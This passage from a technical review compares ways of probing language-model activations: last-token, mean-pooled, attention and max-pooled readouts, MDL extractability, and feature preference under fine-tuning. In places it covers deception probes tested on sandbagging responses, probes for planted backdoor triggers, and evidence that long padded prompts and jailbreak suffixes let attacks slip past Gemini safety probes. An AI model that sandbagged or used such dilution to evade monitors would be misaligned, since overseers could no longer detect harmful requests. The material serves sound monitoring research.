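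These comparisons also depend on the layer. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) studied probes for rhetorical questions in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Averages retained useful information about wording at early layers, while the last token seemed to need deeper layers to accumulate similar context. The averages were also less stable on one of the two data sets. A researcher who compared the two positions only at one early layer could wrongly conclude that the last token never carries the information.

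### Whether the same direction appears again

A probe can be accurate even if its direction changes from one sample of texts to the next. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* also compared how stable the direction is at the final token and for the average, using sentiment directions from different halves of the topics. At the final token, the agreement between these directions ranged across four models from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

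The researchers repeated the analysis with different divisions of the topics. The order of the three languages was the same in all 77 complete comparisons at the final token, but in only 56 of 65 with the passage average. In the main analysis, the final token also gave more reproducible directions than the average did for every English and Hausa model. Results for Yoruba were mixed, and in one model the average had both higher agreement (0.32 against 0.10) and higher probe accuracy (69 per cent against 63).

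A direction can have high agreement and still reflect something other than sentiment. For Yoruba in the model AfroLlama, averaging gave a direction with 0.94 agreement at one layer. The absolute cosine between that direction and the one separating long messages from short ones was 0.997, so it reflected length almost entirely. The researchers excluded such layers.

One possible cause is the special token that marks the start of a text, which this study included in its averages. Its activation can be far larger than those of other tokens. If its magnitude were 1,000 units (an invented figure), it would contribute 50 units to the average of a 20-token message and 25 to that of a 40-token message. Message length would then shift the average even if the words of the two messages had identical activations. Leaving out special tokens, as Sadeghi and Becker did, removes this particular problem.

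### Fine-tuning can move information to the token that the probe reads

The choice of position also makes it harder to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, as Mosbach and Khokhlova found in 2020 with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. In these older models, every token can use information from both directions, and researchers commonly classified text from a special token at the start. Before fine-tuning, probes on the average of all tokens generally did better than probes on that token.

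Mosbach and Khokhlova fine-tuned the models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They then trained probes to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. In the upper half of the layers, probe accuracy rose by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Probe on the first token | Probe on the average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.73 | 1.45 |
| RoBERTa | 5.35 | 1.74 |
| ALBERT | 3.39 | 0.66 |

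The gains are smaller for the average, which is consistent with the earlier point that fine-tuning may add less knowledge than it seems to. The classifier used in fine-tuning took the first token as input, so training rewarded the model for moving useful information there.

The same could happen at the decision token of a newer model. If a probe there detects a planted trigger only after fine-tuning, the model may have learned to recognise the trigger, or it may have already recognised it and learned to carry that information to the end of the prompt. Probing the trigger's own tokens before fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

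### One template, opposite effects

A 2026 experiment on deception probes, published as a forum post, shows how strongly a result can depend on which tokens a probe reads. The author trained probes on 287 role-playing responses labelled honest or deceptive, then tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions. Some of the test responses were examples of *sandbagging*, or deliberately answering badly to hide an ability. One probe read the average activation over the whole response, and the other read the average over its last four tokens. Both used the same layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

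The author then replaced each response with a single sentence of the form "After considering the question, my answer is ...", keeping the chosen answer and the original label. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank deceptive responses below honest ones.

| Tokens averaged | AUC, original responses | AUC, template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

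The two changes differed by 0.400, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.350 to 0.448. The author had chosen the four-token window using another model and fixed the procedure before testing this one, so the difference is unlikely to come from trying many windows and reporting the best. After the author later fixed a bug in how the code formatted some training responses, the difference was 0.395.

Both probes had access to the same earlier text, including the question, so the contrast doesn't come from giving the question to only one of them, as it might in the grid study. But the author trained a separate probe for each set of tokens, so the probes differed in their weights as well as in the position they read. The result also comes from a single model, which is weak evidence of how common such reversals are.

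The result does not show which features the probes used. The template removed the reasoning that had justified the labels, changed the length and wording of the responses, and put the answer near the end. Most of the honest responses also came from one set of questions and most of the deceptive ones from another, so the source of the question alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each source, but one source had only 21 deceptive responses and the other only 29 honest ones. A dataset with many more examples in these two groups would better test whether either probe responds to deception.

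Neither position worked well with the template, since both scored below 0.5. Reports of a "deception probe's" AUC therefore need to say which tokens the probe read.

### Attention probes and max pooling

A probe doesn't have to give all tokens equal weight or use only one. An *attention probe* learns how to weight them. In the version that the research group EleutherAI describes, a probe with one head computes

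score = Σₜ αₜ (*v·h*ₜ), with αₜ = exp(*q·h*ₜ + *pt*) / Σₛ exp(*q·h*ₛ + *ps*)

Here *h*ₜ is the activation at token *t*. The vector *v* determines which label the token supports, *q* determines how much weight its content gives it, and *p* adjusts that weight for its position. A probe with several heads adds their scores.

The simpler readouts are special cases of this formula:

- If *q* and *p* are zero, every token has the same weight, and the result is a mean-pooled probe.
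- As *p* grows very large, all of the weight moves to the last token.
- If *q* points the same way as *v* and grows very large, the highest-scoring token gets all of the weight, which is max pooling.

In the earlier dilution example, averaging reduced the marker's shift from 12 units to 0.4. Max pooling would keep it at 12, however long the passage is. An attention probe can learn weights that give any result in between.

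EleutherAI compared these readouts on two small Gemma models. Averages beat the last token on one collection of data sets, which included news topics and jailbreak prompts, but did worse on another, called Neurons in a Haystack. Attention probes with eight heads mostly did better than averages, but on Neurons in a Haystack they were not clearly better than last-token probes. The attention probe's formula includes a last-token probe as a special case, but the extra flexibility helps only if training finds good weights.

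Learning which tokens to weight can be difficult when one label is rare. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention probes did consistently worse than matched linear probes on the average of the passage when the training labels were unbalanced. If few examples contain the relevant evidence, training does little to increase the weight on the tokens where it occurs. Balancing the labels helped substantially.

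### Very long prompts

The differences between these readouts become very large when prompts are long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The researchers then hid harmful requests in prompts padded with code, which were up to about a million tokens long.

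| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over attention-weighted windows of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Dilution explains why the average failed, but the attention probe might have been expected to cope. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens and each gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, which corresponds to a difference of 5 in the exponent. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request receives

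20 × 148 / (20 × 148 + 980) ≈ 75 per cent

of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it receives only 0.3 per cent. The weights must add up to 1, so a very large number of ordinary tokens can outweigh the request even if each counts for little. Training on long prompts can teach the probe to make a sharper distinction, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

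Max pooling avoids dilution but raises the risk of false alarms. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one of *T* tokens did so would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^*T*, which is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 59 per cent for 900,000. Real tokens are not independent, but the calculation shows why a threshold chosen on short prompts may not suit long ones. A window of ten tokens is a compromise, because a single unusual token is less likely to set off an alarm and the rest of the prompt can't dilute the window's score.

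A probe that averages over tokens can also fail on short prompts. The mean-pooled probe missed 70 per cent of known jailbreaks, which alter a harmful request, for example by adding a suffix, while the attention probe missed 2.4 per cent. This may be partly because the added text dilutes the average, but jailbreaks can also change the wording of the request, and the attention probe included a small non-linear network that the mean-pooled probe lacked.

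### Whether a learned readout still measures the frozen model

An attention probe does not change the model's weights, but it learns where to find the relevant information. The more it can learn, the less we can infer from its accuracy about how the model organises that information.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) trains three readouts to detect toxic prompts from the activations of the same frozen model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are toxic with the share of toxic prompts that the readout flags.

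| Readout | Trainable weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | About 3,000 | 73.5 |
| One learned weight per token and layer | About 100,000 | 80.5 |
| Multi-head attention | About 35 million | 84.5 |

The 11-point gain came entirely from the readout, since the model was the same in all three cases. The higher score is still evidence that the activations encode the relevant information, but it is weaker evidence that the information is easy to extract, because the third readout needed 35 million trained weights.

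Some of that information may not depend on the model's processing. These readouts combine every layer, including the word vectors that enter the first layer, before attention adds any context. A large enough readout could learn to recognise toxic prompts largely from those vectors. Training the same readout on the word vectors alone would show how much the later layers add.

The decision-token probe and the attention probe both depend on attention, but the model learned which information to bring to the decision token during pretraining, without seeing the probe's labels. A linear probe at that token can reweight the information there, but it can't retrieve information the model didn't bring. It is therefore better evidence of how the frozen model responds to the prompt than an attention probe, which better shows what a new classifier could find anywhere in the passage.

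A probe can also classify more accurately without finding a direction that the model uses. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) trained probes on models that process images as well as text. Attention probes were more accurate than probes trained on averaged activations. But adding the averaged probes' directions to the models' activations changed the output in the intended way more reliably than adding those from unregularised attention probes.

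The grid study did not include an attention probe, and adding one could help explain why fine-tuned classifiers follow short triggers so readily. The probe would read the original activations of the passage, without adding a question or changing the model. If it ranked the triggers as highly as fine-tuning does, learning which tokens to attend to would be enough to produce that preference. If it ranked them as low as the mean-pooled probe does, the question or the changes to the model's weights would be more likely causes.

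## Whether ease of decoding predicts what fine-tuning will use

The grid study trained its probes on two features at once and observed which one they followed. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how easy each feature is to learn on its own, then tested whether fine-tuning uses the easier one. They did this because the results from two ways of studying language models seemed to contradict each other. Probes could decode detailed information about syntax from models such as BERT, but fine-tuned versions of the same models often followed crude cues when tested on sentences written so that those cues gave the wrong answer.

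For example, a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another wrongly labelled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Probes could decode who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90 per cent accuracy, so the model had the information needed to reject the inference. The training data also contained evidence against relying on word overlap, since the first sentence did not imply the second in 10 per cent of the pairs with overlapping words.

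Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on how extractable it is compared with a competing feature and how many training examples count against the competing feature.

### Measuring extractability in bits

Accuracy is a poor measure of extractability, because with enough data a classifier may detect an easy feature and a hard one equally well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured how many bits it takes to send someone the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for a set of texts, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first block of labels uncompressed, at one bit each if there are two classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. If the probe gives the correct label probability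 *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has the full set.

With *K* classes, *tᵢ* labels sent by the end of block *i* and a probe *pᵢ* trained on those labels, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁)

This total is an estimate of the *minimum description length*, or MDL. A short code means that the probe learned the feature from few examples. The following invented example compares two features that a probe can detect with 99 per cent accuracy after training on all 800 labels:

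| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.1 = 20 bits | 200 × 0.6 = 120 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 | 400 × 0.05 = 20 bits | 400 × 0.2 = 80 bits |
| **Total** | | **160 bits** | **390 bits** |

Ranking tasks by description length can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Voita and Titov trained probes on the lowest layer of ELMo, an older language model, to predict either the part of speech of each word or a tag assigned at random to that word. Accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3 per cent against 93.7), but encoding them took about 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the parts of speech. The probe could memorise the random tags, but it needed more examples to do so.

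### Twenty pairs of features

Lovering and colleagues called the feature that determines the correct label the *target* and the crude cue the *spurious* feature. If the target is code and the spurious feature is Spanish, the training set starts with equal numbers of Spanish code and English prose. They then add some Spanish prose, correctly labeled "prose", as evidence against the cue.

In the experiments, models classified short sentences built from templates as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one task, the target feature was "ever" appearing in a context that permits it, and the cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the cue and is ungrammatical. Other tasks tested subject-verb agreement or missing objects, with cues such as sentence length, tense or a particular opening word.

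These templates gave 20 pairs of features. For each pair, the researchers began with 2,000 training sentences and varied the share that had the cue without the target, from 0 to 50 per cent in seven steps. They recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned model labelled the test sentences almost perfectly. They then compared that share with MDL(spurious)/MDL(target), a ratio that is higher when the target is relatively easy to extract.

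The table gives Spearman correlations between the evidence each model needed and three measures of extractability. A negative value in the first column means that models needed less evidence when the target was easier to extract relative to the cue. The second column replaces MDL with the area under the loss curve, another measure of how quickly a classifier learns. The third uses only the cue's MDL.

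| Model | MDL ratio | Loss-curve ratio | MDL of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.45 |

The relation holds in all four models, but its strength is uncertain. With 20 pairs, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT and −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2. The pairs also share three kinds of grammar and a few cues, so they are not 20 independent tests. The models rank differently depending on the measure, so it is unwise to conclude that the rule works better for BERT than for T5.

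For RoBERTa, the cue's MDL predicted the result almost as well as the ratio did, probably in part because MDL varied much more among cues than among targets. Within each model, the longest MDL for a cue was at least 15 times the shortest, while the longest for a target was less than 10 times the shortest. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that models readily adopt easy cues than that they readily adopt easy targets.

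Even so, some models learned the target without any evidence against the cue. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, these models often correctly labelled sentences that contained only the cue, even though the two features had always occurred together in training. The grid experiment tests this situation.

### Synthetic sequences and a missing conflict cell

The researchers also trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to encode. The targets ranged from equally easy to very hard:

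| Target | MDL of the target |
|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 290 bits |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175,740 bits |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242,200 bits |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397,640 bits |

With the easiest target, the network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the training sequences contained the cue without the target. With the hardest, it kept making errors even when such sequences made up a large share of the data. The two longest codes exceed 200,000 bits, the length needed to send every label uncompressed, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and then made confident wrong predictions about the next blocks. These lengths show that the targets were hard, but the exact ratios between them mean little.

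The tests on real sentences covered only one of the two cases where the target and cue conflict, sentences with the cue alone, because sentences with the target alone were difficult to write. A model that learned to label a sentence grammatical only if both features are present would label all of these test sentences correctly and fit the training data at every level of evidence. Near-perfect scores therefore don't prove that a model relied on the target alone. The synthetic tests did include target-only sequences, and some networks failed on them even though they could recognise the target when the cue was also present.

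### The classifier was not a frozen probe

Lovering and colleagues measured extractability as minimum description length (MDL), which they computed by fine-tuning the whole model on one feature at a time, "without freezing any parameters". Voita and Titov, by contrast, trained only a probe. Lovering and colleagues' result therefore shows that how quickly fine-tuning learns each feature on its own predicts which one it uses when both are available. They describe their measure as a probing technique and conclude that probing can reveal a pretrained model's inductive biases, but their result doesn't establish that a probe on frozen activations would make the same prediction.

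Under the linear account of fine-tuning, a feature that is quick to learn on its own should also be strong against a rival feature. Suppose a feature shifts the model's average gradient by *D*. A step of training on that feature alone moves the weights along *D*, which separates the log-odds of the two classes by an amount proportional to *D·D* = |*D*|². The feature's strength in a contest is also proportional to |*D*|². A frozen probe depends on activation shifts instead, and these can rank the features differently.

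This might help reconcile the 2021 result with the 2026 grid study, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, whose probes were frozen, though the results may not conflict. In the grid study, how far a feature shifts the averaged activations had a correlation of 0.63 with its fine-tuning strength, which is within the range Lovering and colleagues found, ignoring the sign. The figures also measure different things, since the grid study relates the activation shifts of 37 features to their strengths, while Lovering and colleagues relate the extractability of 20 pairs to the evidence a model needed.

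Several other differences could matter as much as freezing:

- **The features.** Lovering and colleagues used grammatical features and simple cues in single sentences. Much of the disagreement in the grid study came from planted triggers and safety-related features in longer passages.
- **The measure.** Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier on each feature separately. The grid study's probes learned from two features at once, so their results show a preference, not a speed of learning.
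- **The models.** BERT and RoBERTa read a sentence in both directions and classified it with a newly added output layer. Qwen3-1.7B reads from left to right and answered with a letter.

One could separate the effect of freezing the model's weights from the other effects by measuring the MDL of each of the grid study's 37 features with a mean-pooled probe on the frozen model, with a decision-token probe on the frozen model, and with all of the model's weights trainable. If only the last measurement predicted the fine-tuning strengths well, the frozen weights would be the main reason for the disagreement. If the decision-token probe on the frozen model predicted them equally well, the choice of token would matter more.

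In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) treat the representation and the probe as a single model and ask how well that model suits a task. On this view, an MDL score describes a feature only in relation to a particular classifier and training method.

Probes on a frozen model can predict how well it will perform after fine-tuning. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) used three probe accuracies per model to predict the fine-tuned scores of 25 models on six language tasks. The prediction errors were about 40 to 80 per cent smaller than when random numbers were used instead of probe accuracies. But 20 of the 25 models were deliberately damaged versions of four others, and the damage could have lowered both probe accuracy and fine-tuned performance. A model's overall score also would not show which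 of two confounded features it used.

### Evidence from image models

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) provides better support for frozen decoding. Hermann and Lampinen trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations of untrained image networks. Colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. Afterwards, colour was still easier to decode than shape, and shape was still easier to decode than texture.

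Agreement on two pairs of features is limited evidence, since chance alone would produce it a quarter of the time. The same pattern appeared in two network designs, but both were trained on the same kind of images. Hermann and Lampinen also inferred the networks' preference from what a classifier could decode after training. This measures which feature remained extractable, but not which one determined the networks' answers.

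A second experiment tested more directly which features a network uses. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One half of the list contained a feature that a linear classifier could detect, and the other half contained one that requires a non-linear rule, like the same-letter example. The harder feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easier one did. They measured how much the network relied on each feature by making the other one useless at test time.

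The network relied more on the easier feature even when that feature was right only 80 per cent of the time and the harder one was right 90 per cent of the time. Ease of extraction can therefore outweigh a clear difference in reliability, at least for a small network trained on 256 examples.

Training could also make a useful feature harder to decode. When colour and shape both predicted the label, shape was harder to decode from some layers than before training. Someone who probed only the trained network might wrongly conclude that it had never represented shape well.

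### Training with rewards

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the same rule applies to reinforcement learning. This kind of training scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had the target feature and a negative tone otherwise. A separate model scored the tone.

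When the target and the cue always occurred together in training, the model earned more reward on the conflict prompts if the target was relatively easy to extract. For harder targets, the researchers recorded how many training prompts had to contain the cue alone before the model did well on such prompts:

| Target | Cue | MDL(cue)/MDL(target) | Cue-only prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
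| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |

The order fits the hypothesis, but three tasks are too few to establish a trend, and the uncertainties of the first two ratios overlap. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. This is reasonable for studying successful training, but it hides how often training failed.

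For most tasks, more evidence against the cue improved performance on prompts with only the cue, but did not reliably improve it on prompts with only the target. The model may have learned what to do with each kind of prompt in its training data without learning the target as a general rule. With the hardest target and the most evidence, the model's reward also fell on prompts with both features. The researchers suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which earns a high reward when most training prompts lack the target.

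### Debiasing can make a cue easier to decode

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that models trained to rely less on a cue represented it more clearly, the opposite of what one might expect if fine-tuning tends to use features that are easy to decode. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using several methods that discourage reliance on cues. They then froze each model and trained a linear probe to detect the cue.

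One cue was whether the second sentence consists of words from the first in the same order. The table reports *compression*, the length of the uncompressed labels divided by the MDL, so a higher value means the cue is easier to extract. The accuracy figures are for test pairs where the cue suggests that the second sentence follows from the first when it does not.

| Model | Compression | Accuracy when the cue misleads |
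|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – |
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Debiasing by confidence regularisation | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiasing by focal loss, most accurate version | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Mendelson and Belinkov correlated how much debiasing improved a model's behavior with how extractable the cue became, for seven combinations of cue and data set. Six correlations were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each involved only six to eight models, so the individual values are imprecise. On one data set, two methods improved accuracy without making the cue easier to extract. Still, debiasing clearly can make a cue easier to extract while the model relies on it less.

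This doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability *before* the model learned the task. A model may also need to detect a cue to correct for it. For instance, it could learn to check word order more carefully when two sentences contain the same words.

Focal loss may give the model a more direct reason to keep track of the cue. It trains a weak model to predict labels from the cue, then gives each example the weight

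(1 − *p*)^γ

where *p* is the weak model's probability for the correct label and γ controls the strength of debiasing. Suppose the second sentence follows in 90 per cent of the pairs with overlapping words, and the weak model has learned exactly this probability. With γ = 2, those pairs each get a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, while the exceptions get 0.9² = 0.81. The first group then has a total weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the exceptions have 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. Overlap now predicts, at odds of 9 to 1, that the second sentence does *not* follow.

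In this simplified case, the two groups balance at γ = 1, and larger values make overlap increasingly useful as a reversed cue. This would fit Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that raising γ from 1 to 4 made the cues steadily easier to extract. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't cover their other debiasing methods. A test could check whether heavily debiased models underestimate how often one overlapping sentence follows from the other.

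### Repeating the test on newer models

BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 date from 2018 to 2020, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2021 experiment on language models from 2025 or 2026. The grid study comes closest, but it did not measure MDL or vary the number of examples that broke the correlation. Whether ease of learning predicts feature use in current models therefore remains largely untested.

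A newer measure could make the experiment easier to repeat. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, set out to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. They add up the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtract the loss that the final model would have on the same number of new examples:

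excess description length = Σᵢ lossᵢ − *n* × (final test loss)

The first term is an MDL for the whole model, like the one Lovering and colleagues used. It is calculated from the records of the first pass through the data, so it doesn't require retraining the model on successively larger blocks.

The subtraction matters when some labels are wrong. If 5 per cent of the labels for lying were wrong at random, even a perfect detector of lies would need about 0.29 bits per label, or 229 bits for 800 labels. Ordinary MDL would count these bits and make lying look harder to learn than it is. Excess description length removes them if the test labels contain errors at the same rate.

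A low value could mean that the model needed to learn very little, but Donoway and colleagues show that random labels also give a value near zero, because the model learns nothing that helps with new examples. Telling these cases apart also requires the final test loss. Learning the answer format can add to the code length early in training. With the grid study's prompt, for instance, the model must first learn to answer with X or Y, which would lengthen the code for every feature. One could reduce this added length by first training the model to answer with those letters on an unrelated task.

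Donoway and colleagues develop the theory with small examples and do not test which of two features a model prefers. Applying their measure to the grid study's features would take one fine-tuning run for each feature and random seed. Repeating the rest of the 2021 experiment would also mean adding conflict examples in increasing numbers and testing both conflict cells each time.

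## What shifts a classifier from one feature to the other

In the grid study, feature strengths predicted which of two confounded features a classifier would follow under fixed conditions. The researchers also varied the prompt's instruction, how pronounced the weaker feature was, the model and the training data, one at a time. Most of these changes affected fine-tuned classifiers far more than mean-pooled probes.

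### Naming the intended feature

The simplest change is to tell the model which feature to look for. For numerical density, the researchers wrote a new prompt instructing the model to classify the passage only by how many specific figures it contained, answering X if there were many and Y if there were almost none. They also wrote a neutral prompt of the same form that named no feature. They named each feature of all 663 pairs in turn, which gave 1,326 conditions.

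The fine-tuned classifier shifted towards the named feature in the large majority of conditions, while the mean-pooled probe barely shifted. The fine-tuned classifier usually shifted even when it had previously relied more on the other feature, which is the case that matters to someone trying to correct a classifier.

Some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, had smaller margins when the prompt named them. The researchers suggest that a feature near the top has little room to gain and can only move down. That explains why naming leetspeak doesn't increase its margin, but not why the margin shrinks. Chance variation between training runs could account for some of the decreases, and repeating the runs would show how much.

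The comparison between the two methods is also uneven because the instruction explains which label goes with which value of the feature, and a language model can act on that before fine-tuning. When the prompt doesn't explain X and Y, the model's log-odds before fine-tuning should depend little on the passage. With the instruction, they may already favour the named feature, even in the conflict cells. A probe has no such starting point and learns only from the labels, which fit both features equally well.

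Part of the fine-tuned classifier's shift may therefore come from the original model's tendency to follow the instruction. Measuring the original model's log-odds under the same prompt would show how large that part is.

If an instruction already supplies part of the answer, training has less to add, and the model may not produce that part once the instruction is removed. *Inoculation prompting* uses this effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on responses that were always in Spanish and in capitals, with an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, so training changed the model's general behavior less. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation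 Prompting*, report that instructions work better when they elicit the unwanted behavior more strongly.

A developer who trains a classifier with an instruction that names code, then drops the instruction afterwards, might therefore get a classifier that follows code less than one trained without the instruction. The inoculation results concern how a model responds to users, so they don't establish this effect in classifiers, but it is a risk worth testing for.

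### Why the average barely moves

In the naming experiment, the instruction came before the passage, so it could have affected the activations of the passage tokens. The researchers found that these activations barely changed either, and they conclude that naming a feature changes the model's answer but not how it represents the passage.

Even a large change in the activations might not shift the probe towards either feature. Suppose the instruction adds the same vector *d* to every passage's average activation. All four corners of the parallelogram then move by *d*, so its sides keep their lengths. The probe moves towards the named feature only if the instruction lengthens that feature's side relative to the other.

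Prompts had no reliable effect of this kind in older models either. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) trained probes on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, mostly using averaged activations. They compared texts with no prompt, a prompt for the right task, a prompt for a different task, or a string of random words. Relevant prompts gave no consistent advantage. The choice of prompt made almost no difference when they computed the prompt and text vectors separately and then averaged them, which is expected because this adds the same vector to every text. They caution that their results may not hold for larger models trained to follow instructions.

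In newer models, a question seems to act mainly through attention. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, studied six instruction-tuned models, including Qwen3-1.7B. They placed the question after the text, so it could not affect the text's activations, and measured how strongly the answer position attended to each token of the text. For example, they asked what a customer felt and what the same customer needed. The attention weights for the two questions hardly differed in the first half of the layers, then diverged between 40 and 70 per cent of the way through the model. The weights differed far less in versions of the models without instruction tuning.

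Luo and Chatziafratis then transferred Qwen3-1.7B's attention weights to separate models that turn a text into a single vector and were never given the question. On a test where a model scores 100 if it ignores the question and 200 if it always follows it, the scores of five of these models rose from 100 to between 125 and 158.

Luo and Chatziafratis found that linear probes could already decode the country of a news article from the original vectors with 94 to 96 per cent accuracy, and that the new token weights changed this by less than a point. But when they grouped the articles by similarity, the new weights made the groups match the countries better by 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale. A vector can therefore encode a feature clearly without that feature dominating it, and changing how much each token counts can make the feature dominant.

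This could explain the result of the naming experiment. A mean-pooled probe gives every token the same weight whatever the instruction, so it misses any change in where the model attends. One could test this with a probe that averages the passage's activations using the attention weights from the decision token. If that probe moved towards the named feature, a change in attention would be enough to explain why naming works, without any change to the model's weights.

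### Probing after a question

The decision-token probe would be the most useful comparison, because it reads the frozen model at the token where attention has gathered information for the answer. The grid study reports no result for this probe under naming. Fine-tuned classifiers may therefore have switched features because training changed their weights, or only because they answer from a different token.

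Other studies suggest that the output of a probe placed near the answer would depend on the question. *Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of turning a text and an instruction into one vector. With a chat version of Llama 2, vectors taken from the generated answer reflected the instruction better than vectors averaged over the prompt.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested what they call *prompted probing* on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. After each passage, they asked the model a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. These probes beat last-token probes on the passage alone, especially with few training examples. Averaging the activations over all tokens did substantially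 worse than using the last token.

A task description placed only after the passage helped almost as much as one placed both before and after it. The passage's activations can't depend on later text, so most of the benefit must come from the information that attention moves to the last token.

Prompted probes also did at least as well as unprompted ones when the test passages were in other languages or in a different format, though the benefit varied. But Tillman and Mossing compared probes with and without a question, whereas the grid study compared a prompt that names a feature with one that doesn't. They also measured the probes' accuracy, not which of two confounded features the probes used. Running the grid experiment on the decision-token probe with both the neutral and the naming prompts would test whether naming a feature changes which one the probe uses.

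### Making the weaker feature more pronounced

The researchers also rewrote passages to make the losing feature more pronounced. They could do this for 33 of the 37 features (text already in capitals, for example, can't be capitalized further). For lying, they made every sentence false. In one passage, the tides are caused by clockwork engines that an Emperor Neptune VII had installed under the Atlantic in 1812.

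That test compared the influence of lying and emotional tone on the classifier. The classifier labelled the passage about tides "not emotional" at 5.6 nats, although everything in it was false. It labelled a truthful but gushing passage about the human skeleton "emotional" at 10.4 nats. Tone outweighed lying by an average of 8 nats across these two passages.

| | Mean-pooled probe | Fine-tuned classifier |
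|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the more pronounced feature | 0.22 nats | 3.7 nats |
| Typical margin in decisive contests | 5–20 nats | 10–30 nats |
| Contests in which the winner changed | 1 of 663 | 58% of near-ties |

The fine-tuned classifiers shifted by 2.2 nats when one feature clearly won, 4.4 nats when the contest was closer and 6.7 nats when the two features nearly tied. None of the clear wins changed.

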